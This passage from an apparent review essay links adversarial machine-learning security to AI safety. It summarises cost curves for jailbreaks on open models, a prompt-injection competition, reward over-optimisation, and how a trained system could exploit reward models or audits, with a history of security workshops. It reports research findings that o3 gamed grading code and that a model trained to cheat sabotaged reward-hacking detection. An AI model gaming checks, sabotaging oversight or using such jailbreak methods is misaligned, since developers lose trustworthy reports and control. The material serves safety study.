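| Attempts allowed | Requests that have succeeded | Average cost, cheap attack (trillion operations) | Average cost, expensive attack (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 5 of 10 | 9 | 90 |
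| 3 | 6 of 10 | 11.5 | 115 |

In the second row, the cheap attack costs 9 rather than 10 because only eight of the ten requests need a second attempt (5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9). An ordinary report would give both attacks a success rate of 60 per cent. On a graph, the two curves reach the same height, but one reaches it at a tenth of the cost. Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise each curve by the cost at which half the requests have succeeded, which here is 9 for the cheap attack and 90 for the other.

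They applied this to ten open models, using three attacks. The first disguises requests with ready-made templates, such as role-play or a simple code. The second has a language model rewrite the request after each refusal. The third uses gradients to find a string of gibberish to add to the request. The table gives some results for the first and third attacks.

| Model | Templates: cost to reach half (trillion operations) | Templates: success after ten steps | Gradients: cost to reach half (trillion operations) | Gradients: success after ten steps |
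|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 94% | 399.7 | 73% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 | 86% | Not reached | 36% |
| The same with extra safety training | 24.5 | 83% | 189.0 | 67% |

Making Qwen2.5 larger raised the effort needed for the gradient attack twentyfold, but the effort needed for templates less than threefold. An attacker would naturally use templates, so the extra size protects the model much less than the gradient figures suggest. The extra safety training made Qwen3 slightly harder to attack with templates but considerably easier to attack with gradients, which a test using only templates would have missed. Ehghaghi and colleagues think the training had this mixed effect because the developers used attacks in ordinary language and not gibberish.

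"Not reached" is a weaker result than it sounds, because Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped every attack after ten steps. According to Nasr and colleagues, the standard version of the gradient attack runs for 500 steps. Ehghaghi and colleagues also did not adapt their attacks to any defence or test closed frontier models, so a skilled attacker could probably do better with fewer resources.

Athalye and colleagues raise a more basic objection in earlier work, arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues accept that the computation an attack needs can provide security, as it does in cryptography, but only when it exceeds what current technology can deliver. A defence that can be broken in a few days on a rented cluster doesn't qualify. The attacks here needed far less computation than that. The gradient attack took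 up to ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or about three minutes each.

Ehghaghi and colleagues reply that real attackers have budgets and will give up if an attack costs more than it is worth. This is reasonable for a scammer who needs thousands of successes, but less so for a hostile government or anyone who can copy a jailbreak that someone else found. The researchers demonstrate a similar kind of reuse themselves, in which gibberish they had prepared on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15 per cent of requests to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Measuring attacks by computation also leaves out human effort, which matters because people still find many of the best attacks.

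The two proposals fix different faults, and researchers could use both. A cost curve is reliable only if success is well defined, and Ehghaghi and colleagues still rely on a language model to judge success. When they separated the types of harm, as Schwinn and colleagues recommend, the cost of succeeding on half the requests varied about fivefold within one model, and cybercrime requests cost the least. Developers may train for a narrow, repeatable test, as they did with small changes to images. Neither proposal removes the need for an attacker who studies the particular defence.

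### Current safeguards against casual and determined attackers

Safeguards now matter more because some developers rely on them to release their most capable models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also warns that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

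British and American government institutes also helped to run a prompt-injection competition that tested safeguards against human attackers. Participants broke all 13 models, although the success rate ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent of attempts. How reassuring the lower rate is depends on the attacker.

Suppose a scammer hides the same instruction in emails to 10,000 AI assistants. If each email has an 8.5 per cent chance of working, the scammer catches about 850 people. If a defence lowers that chance to 0.5 per cent, the number falls to about 50. For a company trying to protect its customers as a group, that is a large improvement, and it doesn't matter much that the defence is imperfect.

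An attacker trying to compromise one executive's AI assistant can keep sending different emails and needs only one to work. The average attack success rate is a poor guide to that executive's risk, because even the most resistant model in the competition withstood every attempt on some tasks but failed at least once on others.

The type of harm matters as much as the type of attacker. Abusive replies, bad advice and petty fraud do damage roughly in proportion to how often they happen, so a safeguard that stops 99 per cent of them prevents most of the harm. But someone who extracts instructions for a weapon once can pass them on, and stopping the other 99 attempts then achieves very little.

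## When the adversary is the training process or the AI system

A developer who expects no attackers still has reasons to study attacks. In *Control and security*, a short 2016 forum post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that security problems are basically the same as "control problems", the problems of keeping AI systems under human control. He had taken much of this view from Ian Goodfellow, and he recommended the language of security partly because it sounds less exotic.

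*Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* summarises a longer post in which Christiano gave two reasons for connecting AI safety with security. First, an AI system used in the real world has to keep working when people attack its code, hardware or rewards. Second, an attacker will probably cause any serious failure that might arise by itself in a very capable system before it arises that way.

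The argument that security research serves AI safety needs four premises.

1. Rare failures can be catastrophic.
2. Attacks find rare failures that ordinary testing misses.
3. Training searches for errors in whatever scores the model, so it will exploit a weak reward model even if no person attacks it.
4. Methods built to resist human attackers also work in these cases.

If all four hold, much of the research on attacks and defences is safety research, even if the researchers don't see it that way.

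### Premise 1: rare failures can be catastrophic

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) describes a hypothetical self-driving car company that decides one accident caused by its car would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car therefore does more good than harm only if its chance of causing an accident is below one in 100 million per mile. A car that crashed once every 10 million miles would do very well in almost any test, but the company would do better not to deploy it.

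Some flaws do less harm. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, describes a reward model that gives a car 1 point for reaching its destination, 3 points for circling the block when certain stickers are on the road signs, and −10 points for crashing. An attacker with stickers can make a car trained on these scores circle the block, but the worst result is a late passenger, because the reward model still correctly penalizes crashing.

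The premise is therefore true of some failures, and a safety researcher has to work out which. FAR.AI's researchers suggest that an AI system's willingness to accept correction is high-stakes, while most of its small decisions are not. They would call robustness "solved" if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could still trick a system into giving them 10 per cent more in every trade. Robust accuracy weights every error equally, so it may improve without high-stakes errors becoming any rarer.

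### Premise 2: attacks find failures that testing misses

Ordinary testing is a poor way to show that a failure is rare. A tester who tries random inputs is as likely to find a failure as an attacker who does the same, and needs about 3/ε trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that happens at rate ε. For example, a car company would have to drive about 300 million miles without an accident to be 95 per cent confident that its car has fewer than one accident per 100 million miles.

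Engineers can supplement tests of conventional software by reading the code and checking each component separately. Hendrycks and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, point out that a neural network has no modules to check this way. Testing it on specific cases tells developers little about other cases, and they can't make it error-free with short patches.

Uesato and colleagues measured how much testing a deliberate search for failures could save. They trained agents for two simulated tasks. In one, the agent drove a car around a randomly generated track and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, it controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing pose, and it failed if the body fell over. The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

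Because this failure is so rare, a search has almost no information to guide it. An attacker on an image classifier can follow a gradient, but here each episode shows only whether the agent fell, and it almost never does. The researchers therefore used records from earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed far more often during training, to train a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. To test the finished agent, they drew many starting conditions, ran only the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives medians over five agents for each task.

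| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes to find a failure, guided search | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the search was about 61 times faster overall. A tester would have needed more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the agent needed for its whole training.

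A tester who runs only hard cases can't directly observe how often the agent fails in ordinary use, but can estimate it by weighting each failure by how common its starting conditions are in ordinary use compared with the test. If 1 per cent of tracks are hard, and the car crashes on one hard track in 100 and never on the others, its true failure rate is one in 10,000. If the tester makes half of 1,000 trials hard, the car will crash about five times. Hard tracks are 50 times as common in the test as in ordinary use, so each crash counts as 1/50, and the estimate is 5/50 divided by 1,000, or one in 10,000. In 1,000 random trials, the tester would most likely have seen no crashes.

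With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate reliably to within a factor of three, compared with 510,000 for random testing. They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 saved versions of the agent. Under random testing, 36 of the 50 tied with no failures, while the guided tests let them pick a version that was more than three times as reliable.

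Their search used only starting conditions that the agent could meet in ordinary use, so every failure it found could happen without an attacker. This is better evidence for the premise than most attack papers provide, because an altered photograph may never occur outside the laboratory. Although the failures needed no attacker, the organisers of a 2018 security workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, included the work in their programme.

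The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. The researchers tested a cruder version of this assumption by rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. For one humanoid agent, none of these conditions caused a failure, although the agent still failed in other cases. The method would also be little help in finding behaviour that appears only late in training, or a planted backdoor whose trigger never appeared in the records.

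Christiano's prediction that attackers will find serious failures early has a similar gap. One reader of *Control and security* objected that an AI system may have information that no attacker has. A system might fail only when its input contains a password that an outsider could not guess, or something that nobody can yet compute, such as two different files with the same cryptographic fingerprint. These examples are contrived, although the proofs about undetectable backdoors show that a malicious trainer could build something like the first. A plainer and stronger version of the objection is that a system running inside a company can reach data and people that outside attackers cannot.

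The same reader noted that Christiano's prediction depends on timing. Attackers can give early warning only if there is a period when systems are capable enough to show the problem but not yet capable enough to cause a disaster by themselves. If capabilities rose very quickly, that period might be too short to learn much from.

### Premise 3: training exploits whatever scores the model

Training a language model against a reward model is a search for high-scoring answers. It equally favours good answers and bad ones that the reward model overrates.

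The simplest such search is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that the reward model scores 99 per cent of answers correctly but gives its top score to the other 1 per cent, which are worthless. A single random answer is worthless 1 per cent of the time. The best of 10 is worthless if any of the 10 is, which happens 9.6 per cent of the time. This rises to 63 per cent for the best of 100 and over 99 per cent for the best of 500. The reward model's error rate is the same in every case, but more answers mean more chances to trigger an error. An attacker who sends random inputs until one works relies on the same effect, except that here the developer makes the attempts.

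Researchers measure how far a search has moved a model from its ordinary behaviour by the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new process is than the old one to produce each answer it gives. For best-of-n selection there is an exact formula. Let u be the share of the model's ordinary answers that score below a given answer. For one random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has a u below some value only if all n do, so its density is n × uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

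KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of ln u for the best of n answers is −1/n. For n = 100, this is 4.605 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. By comparison, a model that gave only answers from the top 1 per cent of its ordinary range would have a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6. The formula assumes that no two answers tie, and gives an upper limit if they can.

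In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used this measure to study reward over-optimisation, in which a model's score keeps rising while the quality that the score is supposed to represent falls. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimised language models against the small ones, and checked the results with the large one. The large model's scores went up at first and then came down. For best-of-n selection, they found that true quality followed the curve

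quality = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL,

with constants α and β that depended on the reward model. The table works this out for invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.3, with quality measured from the level of an unselected answer.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence (nats) | True quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.8 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.82 |
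| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.40 |

Quality peaks at about 43 answers, and by 10,000 the developer has lost more than half of the gain. The reward model's score rises throughout the table, so a developer who looked only at that score would keep adding answers. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models, and those trained on more human comparisons, gave better results before quality fell.

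Developers usually respond by limiting the search. When they train a model by trial and error, they subtract from its score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the model and its earlier version, so that it stays close to its earlier behaviour. FAR.AI's essay notes that reward models for language have needed this penalty even when developers kept retraining them, because the reward models still gave high scores to gibberish. Human judges can also be fooled. In one experiment, people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping an object, and it learned to only look as if it were grasping the object.

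Such cases, which researchers call reward hacking, had become common in capable models by 2025. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, described several examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write fast code for a graphics processor. The model's program found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and disabled the step that the software needed for accurate timing. METR found some form of cheating in about 30 per cent of o3's runs on one set of research tasks, but in less than 1 per cent on a larger set of other tasks.

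METR thought the difference probably arose because o3 could read all the scoring code in the first set. This is the distinction between a white-box and a black-box attack, with the model being tested as the attacker. When METR asked o3 whether the user intended this kind of cheating, it answered no all ten times, so ignorance of the user's wishes does not explain the cheating well.

Learning to cheat on tests may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat ended the test program early with a code that meant success. After learning to cheat, the model also misbehaved in situations unrelated to the tests. When the researchers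 asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. If they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

The experiment shows one way a flawed score can lead to a system that works against its developer, without anyone planting a hidden aim. It doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers supplied the documents and chose tasks they knew were exploitable.

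### Helpers that the main system can exploit

FAR.AI's researchers extend the premise beyond reward models. They observe that most plans for aligning a powerful AI system depend on other AI systems, which they call "helpers", to train or check it. For each plan, they ask whether the main system could exploit its helper and whether anything pushes it to do so. The table gives their answers, which they describe as subjective.

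| What the helper does | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the main system's outputs in training, as a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Helps people to judge the outputs, for example by debating them | Medium | High | High |
| Supplies examples for the main system to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Answers parts of a hard question, so that the main system can learn from the combined answer | High | Low | Medium |
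| Audits the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation is relatively safe because training only pushes the main system to match the examples, but the system ends up at roughly human level. In the fourth plan, iterated distillation and amplification, the helper asks copies of itself questions and has good reason to avoid ones they would get wrong. But an error in one answer can spread to everything that depends on it.

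An audit should be hard to exploit because it gives the main system no training signal. But a company that has spent a fortune on a model is unlikely to scrap it after one failed audit, and will probably adjust the training and try again. Suppose each retrained version is still dangerous but has a 5 per cent chance of passing. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 64 per cent. The company has then selected a model for fooling the audit, even if nobody there intended it, much as best-of-n selection picks answers that fool a reward model.

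FAR.AI's researchers largely agree with the objection that most adversarial examples look like plain incompetence, and that an incompetent system is unlikely to endanger humanity. They take the mistakes as a sign that very powerful AI is further away. They do not expect the exploited system to cause the catastrophe itself, but they fear that an incompetent helper system will approve a highly capable main system with the wrong aims.

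### Premise 4: methods built against people carry over

Official advice tends to point safety and security researchers to different sources. Qi and colleagues note that NIST, in its AI risk framework, suggests that AI safety draw on fields such as transport and health care, and that NIST has a separate framework for cybersecurity. The fourth premise implies that safety researchers should read both.

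Some methods transfer easily. Christiano proposed a form of adversarial training that targets catastrophic behavior instead of wrong labels. A "red team" looks for a believable situation in which a trained system would do something catastrophic. If it finds one, the developer adds that situation to the training and the red team tries again.

Other methods depend on keeping the attacker outside, such as disconnecting a model from the internet to protect it from hackers. A reward model can't be isolated this way because it has to interact with the system it scores. FAR.AI's researchers therefore prefer an approach they call fault-tolerant alignment, which assumes that helpers will have flaws and tries to limit the damage. They compare it to the security principle of giving each program only the privileges it needs. For example, the main system should never be able to query a helper that only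 audits, and the developer should keep the audit's results out of training.

Several audits of an AI system give more protection if they work in different ways. Three audits that each miss a dangerous system 10 per cent of the time will all miss it one time in 1,000 if their mistakes are independent, but one time in ten if they share the same blind spot. Adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, so audits that work in similar ways could share a blind spot. A behavioural test and an inspection of the model's internals are more likely to fail independently.

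A reward model has to interact with the system it trains, but the developer can reduce how robust it needs to be. FAR.AI's researchers suggest periodically resetting the main system to an earlier version and retraining it with the latest reward model. In ordinary training, the reward model must never reward an exploit, because the main system will learn from any it finds. With resets, it only has to avoid rewarding the same exploit twice. If the retrained system behaves very differently from the original, the original may have found an exploit.

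In a discussion of Christiano's post, the AI safety writer Wei Dai doubted that security methods could cope with an adversary smarter than the defender. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system: proving it secure, or finding its weaknesses before the attacker does. A more capable AI system might find weaknesses that a red team missed. The red team also learns from people what counts as a catastrophe, so it may overlook kinds that people don't recognise.

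Christiano answered that he would be satisfied with resisting adversaries no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power. He hoped to achieve this by making a system's weak points steadily harder to find. Repetition can already make a system more reliable on a fixed input. If a model answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, the majority of three independent answers is correct 97.2 per cent of the time. But repetition doesn't help with inputs on which the model always fails, and an attacker will look for those. Christiano wanted a comparable procedure that would shrink the set of such inputs each time a developer applied it. He said he had nothing close to a solution, and that the procedure would not remove weaknesses introduced by the learning process itself.

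Proofs would avoid Dai's problem, because a proof holds however clever the attacker is. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* cites this as a reason to build AI on formally verified software. Such software could help protect the computers a model runs on, but it would not fix a reward model that gives high scores to gibberish. A proof that the reward model works would need a formal definition of a good answer, and no one has one.

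FAR.AI's researchers find some hope in the history of cryptography. Codebreakers kept defeating ciphers until well into the twentieth century. A standard introduced in 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, has withstood scrutiny ever since. In 2023 the researchers put a 20 per cent chance on solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, 45 per cent on solving it afterwards, and 35 per cent on never solving it. Solving it only afterwards would still be bad for alignment, because developers would have to train the first transformative systems with helper AIs that those systems could exploit.

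In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Nicholas Carlini offered alignment researchers the history of his own field as a "cautionary tale". He introduced himself as a security person who knew little about alignment. If adversarial machine learning has few defences that work against human attackers, it has few to offer alignment researchers.

The FAR.AI essay argues that a reliable cure for reward hacking must be hard to find, because it could probably be adapted to other robustness problems that many researchers have failed to solve. This is a useful check on optimism, but it assumes that the cure would have to be general. A reward model for one task only has to withstand a search that the developer controls, can watch and can stop, rather than every possible attacker. Security's testing methods, such as adaptive attacks and explicit threat models,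 may therefore be the most worth borrowing, since they are useful even where no defence works.

### Is the aim to defeat an adversary or to avoid building one?

Some alignment researchers think the comparison with security starts from the wrong assumption. In a discussion of the forum post *Useful does not mean secure*, one commenter found it very weird to assume that an AI system will be hostile and far more powerful than people, and then ask how to secure it. The commenter thought this approach should be tried only if all others fail. Alignment aims to build a system that does not look for ways around its developer's wishes, so if it succeeded, there would be no adversary to defend against.

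Writers who recommend thinking like a security engineer often accept this. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an essay on a website about AI alignment, says the difficulty lies in configuring a very capable system so that it does not become an adversary, and compares the strain of this work to that of designing a code against a clever opponent. Another comment in the same discussion quotes a passage from the essay that makes niceness the first line of defence. According to the commenter who raised the objection, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much to popularise the comparison, is cautious for a different reason, namely its view that any strong optimisation, hostile or not, leads to extreme outcomes.

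Best-of-n selection shows how that can happen. Nothing in the procedure is hostile, and picking the best of ten answers mostly helps, but picking from 10,000 yields whichever answer the reward model most overrates. A developer can agree that the goal is a system with no wish to cheat and still need to know how reliable the training scores remain under strong optimization, because those scores partly determine which system the developer gets.

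Another reader of Christiano's post worried that researchers who think in terms of security would neglect problems that have no counterpart there, such as finding out in detail what people value. Security engineers normally settle for a few general rules. Christiano replied that any trouble caused by a gap between an AI system's values and people's would most likely show up in a situation someone had constructed on purpose. He also doubted that anyone needed a detailed account of human values early on, as long as people kept effective control of the system. The reader was sceptical that people could control a very capable system without giving it completely defined values. Their disagreement was about how to align AI, and no result from security research could settle it.

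### Caution where nobody is attacking

*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, AI researcher Quintin Pope's reply to MIRI's founder, makes the broader complaint that machine learning, like most fields, is unlike computer security. Pope says nobody advises parents to raise a child by looking for every way the child could be subverted. He also argues that hackers study a defence and adapt to it, whereas the mathematics of training doesn't change in response to what the developer does. He accepts that security thinking would be right for someone who had already built an AI system that was plotting against them.

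The evidence on premise 3 partly supports each side. Training can exploit a reward model without any intent, so the absence of a thinking opponent is little comfort. But over-optimisation is gradual, and early optimisation improves answers. A security engineer who saw gibberish get the highest scores from a reward model might well discard the model as broken. Developers who did so would have given up one of the methods that made chatbots useful, when limiting the optimisation would have avoided most of the harm.

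The right amount of caution depends on how strongly future training will optimise its scores, and on whether the people in charge can tell when quality has started to fall. They can tell fairly easily when the task is to summarise an article, but much less easily when it is a long research project that no one on the staff could have done. Security habits become more appropriate as systems move towards work that is hard to judge, even if nobody ever attacks them.

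### Could robustness research make AI more capable?

People who worry about the pace of AI development object that robustness research might speed it up, since a model that makes fewer mistakes under attack may simply be a better model. FAR.AI's researchers concede that one of the easiest ways to make a model more robust may be to make it more capable in general. Pre-training, for example, has improved both robustness and capability in image classifiers.

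Their answer is to narrow the gap between a model's average and worst-case performance. Suppose a classifier gets 90 per cent of ordinary images right and 40 per cent under attack. If more computing power raises the figures to 95 and 45, the model improves on both measures but the gap is still 50 points. If a new training method changes them to 88 and 60, the gap falls to 28 points, though the model does slightly worse on ordinary images. They want safety researchers to pursue the second kind of result. The measure needs some care, since a developer could also close the gap by making the model worse on ordinary images.

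Robustness methods have so far tended to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the research has hardly advanced capabilities. It could still speed up the adoption of AI. A bank that won't let an agent handle payments because it is vulnerable to prompt injection might allow it once the agent resists such attacks, and the agent would then have more power to do harm than before.

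## The workshops of 2017 to 2021 and their funding

Security and machine-learning researchers met regularly for years before anyone funded their workshops in the hope of making AI safer. AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security, began in 2008 and meets every year alongside one of the main computer-security conferences. In 2012 researchers spent a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre, discussing how to use machine learning to catch malware, spam and intruders. They worried that attackers would learn to fool it.

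In September 2017 the US Army Research Office supported a one-day workshop on adversarial learning in Palo Alto, California. In the opening slides, *Welcome*, McDaniel, Boneh and colleagues (2017) asked how accurate and resilient machine learning could be, which of its vulnerabilities were general, and which countermeasures were likely to work in practice. They also asked, as questions of ethics, whether a system should use everything it can learn about its surroundings and whether it would treat minorities fairly. Participants could join discussions of privacy, attacks on training or autonomous cyber defence. The agenda did not mention AI safety, but one speaker, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the year before.

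### Attacks and proofs in 2017 and 2018

Three months later Steinhardt and five others organised the workshop *Machine Learning and Computer Security* at NeurIPS (then called NIPS). Two of the others, Nicolas Papernot and Dawn Song, had also spoken in Palo Alto. The organisers wrote that computer security traditionally relies on well-defined attack models and proofs, and that machine learning had neither. They said that attackers could attack a learning system in many ways, that the source of its data was hard to trace, and that researchers had no suitable formal definition of security. They wanted to bring together experts in security and machine learning, and did not mention AI safety.

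Most of the programme was ordinary security research. Speakers described how to detect intruders in a cloud service and how to spot the web addresses that malware generates to contact its controllers. Ian Goodfellow spoke about defending against adversarial examples. BadNets won the prize for best attack, and a provable defence by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong won the prize for best defence. A final session covered formal definitions and verification.

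One of the seven invited talks was about international politics. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI, spoke on "International Security and the AI Revolution". Steinhardt chaired that session, which also included the talk on BadNets, but nothing in the published programme connected the two talks.

Papernot chaired the *Workshop on Security in Machine Learning* at NeurIPS in December 2018, with Florian Tramèr as co-chair and Steinhardt again among the organisers. The organisers blamed many vulnerabilities in machine learning on a habit of designing algorithms for benign environments, where new data resemble the training data. They complained that most research had considered only a few applications and threat models.

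The organisers tried to widen the subject, mainly towards law and society. The researcher danah boyd gave the keynote on a "sociotechnical" approach to security, and another speaker discussed how the law applies to attacks on machine learning. Marta Kwiatkowska's talk had "safety verification" in its title, but in formal verification a safety property is any statement that something bad never happens. A proof that no small change to an image alters its label counts, even if a wrong label would harm nobody.

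NeurIPS lists 30 accepted papers for the workshop, including attacks on malware detectors and speech recognition, and a neural network that guesses passwords. The clearest exception to this focus on attacks is the work by Uesato and colleagues on finding rare failures in simulated driving and walking, which did not require an attacker. The organisers gave it a place in the main programme, so they were open to such work, but their call for papers had not asked for it. The call covered any aspect of machine learning that relates to computer security, and encouraged authors to state a threat model.

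### Safe Machine Learning, 2019

In May 2019, safety researchers made their own attempt to bring the fields together with the ICLR workshop *Safe Machine Learning*. The organisers invited people working on reinforcement learning, formal verification, value alignment, fairness and security. They divided the subject into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (making it withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it). Adversarial attacks came under robustness, along with safe exploration and adapting to new conditions, and reward hacking came under specification.

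In *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, Krakovna (2019), an organiser and alignment researcher at DeepMind, writes that one of the workshop's main goals was to unite researchers on near-term and long-term safety. About 100 people came. Dylan Hadfield-Menell spoke about formalising the problem of aligning a system with human values. Goodfellow urged researchers to consider attackers who can do more than make small changes, and argued for dynamic defences, which keep changing so that an attacker has no fixed target. He had already made the connection to AI safety explicit in an invited talk at another safety workshop that year. CSER (2019), Cambridge University's centre for research on existential risk, lists the talk as "Adversarial Robustness for AI Safety".

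The two groups also read each other's work. ICLR (2019) lists 44 people, apparently the workshop's reviewers, including alignment researchers such as Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Rohin Shah, and security researchers such as Nicholas Carlini and Anish Athalye. Six of the 44 had been on the programme committee of the NeurIPS security workshop five months earlier.

According to Krakovna, one panel thought adversarial robustness could help with alignment, because a system that games its reward function is in effect finding adversarial examples for it. The panellists also warned that similar problems may need different solutions, since a method that fixes a near-term problem may not be general enough to align a more advanced system. A second panel asked for more realistic threat models, better cybersecurity, and richer environments for testing alignment. One suggestion was to have an agent build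 things in the video game Minecraft without disturbing what was already there.

Krakovna sorted the 35 accepted papers by subject.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Long-term safety or value alignment | 5 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Other robustness | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |

Even here, almost three times as many papers were about adversarial examples as about alignment. Krakovna says this reflected the submissions, since half of those on near-term safety were about adversarial examples.

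Security researchers at these workshops could also have seen posters on alignment. David Krueger and colleagues studied systems that make their task easier by changing the world. For instance, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee might wake the owner early to make the answer more predictable. Their experiments produced this kind of behaviour in trained agents and showed a way to avoid it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested how well agents avoid catastrophes in unfamiliar grid worlds, and found that training a separate classifier to block dangerous actions helped. Anthropic's later safeguards against jailbreaks use classifiers in a similar role, but to screen text instead of actions.

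Ryan Carey's paper tested quantilisation, a way to limit how hard a system optimises its score. A quantiliser picks at random from a top share of the options, such as the best-scoring 10 per cent, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a faulty reward model, that 1 per cent of answers are worthless but get the top score. The highest-scoring of 500 answers is almost certainly worthless. An answer picked at random from the top 10 per cent is worthless only one time in ten, because worthless answers make up a tenth of that group. Carey built versions of three standard test environments in which the reward the agent saw differed from the true one. In all three, the quantiliser earned more true reward than an ordinary learning agent or one that imitated examples.

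This is the kind of exchange the organisers hoped for. A security researcher would recognise that an attacker could exploit the faulty score, but might not have thought to defend it by searching less. There is no record of whether any security researcher took up the idea.

### Back to security, 2019 and 2020

Five weeks after the ICLR workshop, the security researchers held one of their own at ICML, another machine-learning conference. ICML (2019) lists ten organisers, seven of whom had organised or spoken at the Army workshop. In *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (ICML, 2019), the organisers stressed that manipulation endangers "public safety and user privacy" and hoped to agree on a rigorous framework for describing attacks. Their call for papers listed the misuse of AI as a topic, but none of the 33 posters has "safety" in its title.

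One of those posters nevertheless mattered a good deal to safety research. Adam Gleave, Stuart Russell and colleagues presented adversarial policies, the method that Gleave and others later used against the Go program KataGo. In the 2019 version, the victims were simulated robots playing simple games against each other. The subject suited both communities because it was an attack that also showed that an agent that performs well against familiar opponents can fail badly against an unfamiliar one.

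In 2020 Papernot and Tramèr again led the workshop, ICLR's *Towards Trustworthy ML*, with Carlini, Carmela Troncoso and Shibani Santurkar. They had planned to hold it in Addis Ababa but moved it online. By then the organisers were openly impatient with much of their own field. They called robustness to small changes a "toy" problem and asked for research on systems that attackers have a reason to fool, such as malware detectors and ad blockers.

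They also suggested two ways to make defence easier. A classifier could be "stateful", meaning that it remembers earlier inputs. It might then notice a customer who sends a thousand nearly identical pictures, as someone searching for an adversarial example often does. A classifier could also fail gracefully, by answering "don't know" or "either a cat or a dog" instead of guessing. Similarly, a self-driving car could slow down when it cannot read a sign, which would be useful whether an attacker or mud had made the sign unreadable.

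The organisers' most unusual request was for research that treats a model's owner as the adversary. A company that runs an unfair or intrusive system may not want to fix it, so the people it affects might alter their own data to protect themselves. For example, they might slightly change a photograph so that a face-recognition system cannot identify them. Under this threat model, an adversarial example is a defence, and a more robust model is worse for the person in the photograph. Alignment researchers instead suspect the model itself, and usually assume that the developer is on their side.

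The call invited experts in machine learning, security, privacy, fairness and ethics, but did not list AI safety. Most of the 16 accepted papers still concerned standard attacks and defences, although one dealt with ordinary image corruption and another with the politics of adversarial machine learning. Biggio and colleagues had planned a week-long Dagstuhl seminar on machine learning security for that August, but the organisers cancelled it.

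### The bridge of 2021

ICLR's May 2021 workshop, *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, was the first in the series run by security researchers to include safety in its title and aims. Its organisers described a security community that studies worst-case attacks and a safety community that studies constraints a system must obey, such as a self-driving car not hitting pedestrians. They said the workshop "makes the first attempts towards bridging the gap of these two communities".

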